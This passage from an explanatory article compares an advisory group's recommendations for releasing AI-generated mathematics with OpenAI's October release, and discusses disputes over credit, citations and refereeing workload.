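The most detailed proposals for such releases come from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* lists nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead. The group can advise any AI company but has no power over its decisions.

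Hairer (2026) wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that AGMAI's members are unpaid and, apart from ordinary confidentiality, have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical support.

AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies, and published its advice a week before the October release. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The rest of the advice is for companies that run such tests anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result, that person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody understands the result yet, the company has further duties.

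The next table sets some of these duties beside what International Business Times, Fakti.bg and Infobae reported about the October release.

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Name the model and publish the prompts | Neither |
| Give a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Some summaries, and estimates of computing use |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state each paper's status | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results |
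| Use a repository that no AI company controls | A GitHub repository that OpenAI updates, with rules for revisions and citations |
| Explain how people chose the problems and how many similar ones the model failed to solve | About 4,000 problems posed, but no list of the failures |

Several of these items would help a referee directly. A repository with permanent identifiers and a record of changes lets an author cite a specific version, which makes later corrections easy to trace. AGMAI also suggests machine-readable data that link each statement in the prose to its formal counterpart. Such links would have made it easier to find where OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code differ. If a proof is only partly formal, the company should state which accepted results the proof assumes.

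The number of failures matters because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Sutherland wants the company to release the unsolved problems too. OpenAI says there are thousands of them. Several mathematicians also suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the more specialised questions. Infobae reported that OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

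The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, accused OpenAI of overlooking the advisory group's main request. In a statement quoted in the Indian Express article *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the association urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. OpenAI says the advisory group is helping it develop good practice for such releases.

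### Credit and workload

A proof can be correct and still use other people's ideas without credit. The UCLA solution to June's problem 1 did not cite work by Dan Turetsky and others that contains similar arguments. One referee wrote that, if the system knew of Turetsky's work, this was "a serious and very concerning oversight". All three referees recommended minor revisions, because First Proof did not let them mark a correct and comprehensible solution lower for its citations. A journal can be stricter, so the referee should report missing credit separately from mathematical errors and let the editor decide how much it should count.

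The same complaint followed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement in September. Infobae reported that more than 8,000 people signed a statement saying the company had released the result too quickly to write it up properly or cite earlier work. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. Alpöge works for Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason to want independent evidence but doesn't show whether the allegation is true.

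Citations may have improved since then. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, found that the October papers he looked at cited other authors better. Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

Even deciding what to read takes time. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even going through the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages, overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his area of number theory and considered only seven relevant, according to Infobae. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Others welcomed the release, including Michael Douglas of Harvard, who said it marked the beginning of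 a new era for mathematics.

AGMAI puts the first part of this burden on the companies. Before a release, they should use their models to search the literature for related ideas and to rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper, with precise statements and no needless jargon. They should then help pay for efforts to understand the results, through existing nonprofit institutions that decide where the money goes. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences but gave no dates. According to Fakti.bg, OpenAI's future releases should also have better explanations and citations and show more clearly which proofs depend on which.

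Refereeing earns little recognition in a mathematician's career, and money doesn't solve that problem. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry discussed it at Harvard in late October. They recommended in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) that universities change their incentives to reflect the value of different kinds of scholarly work. They also called for curated repositories of results, and for formal proofs that supplement existing practice under the guidance of subject experts. They acknowledged that many of these changes may at first add to faculty workloads.
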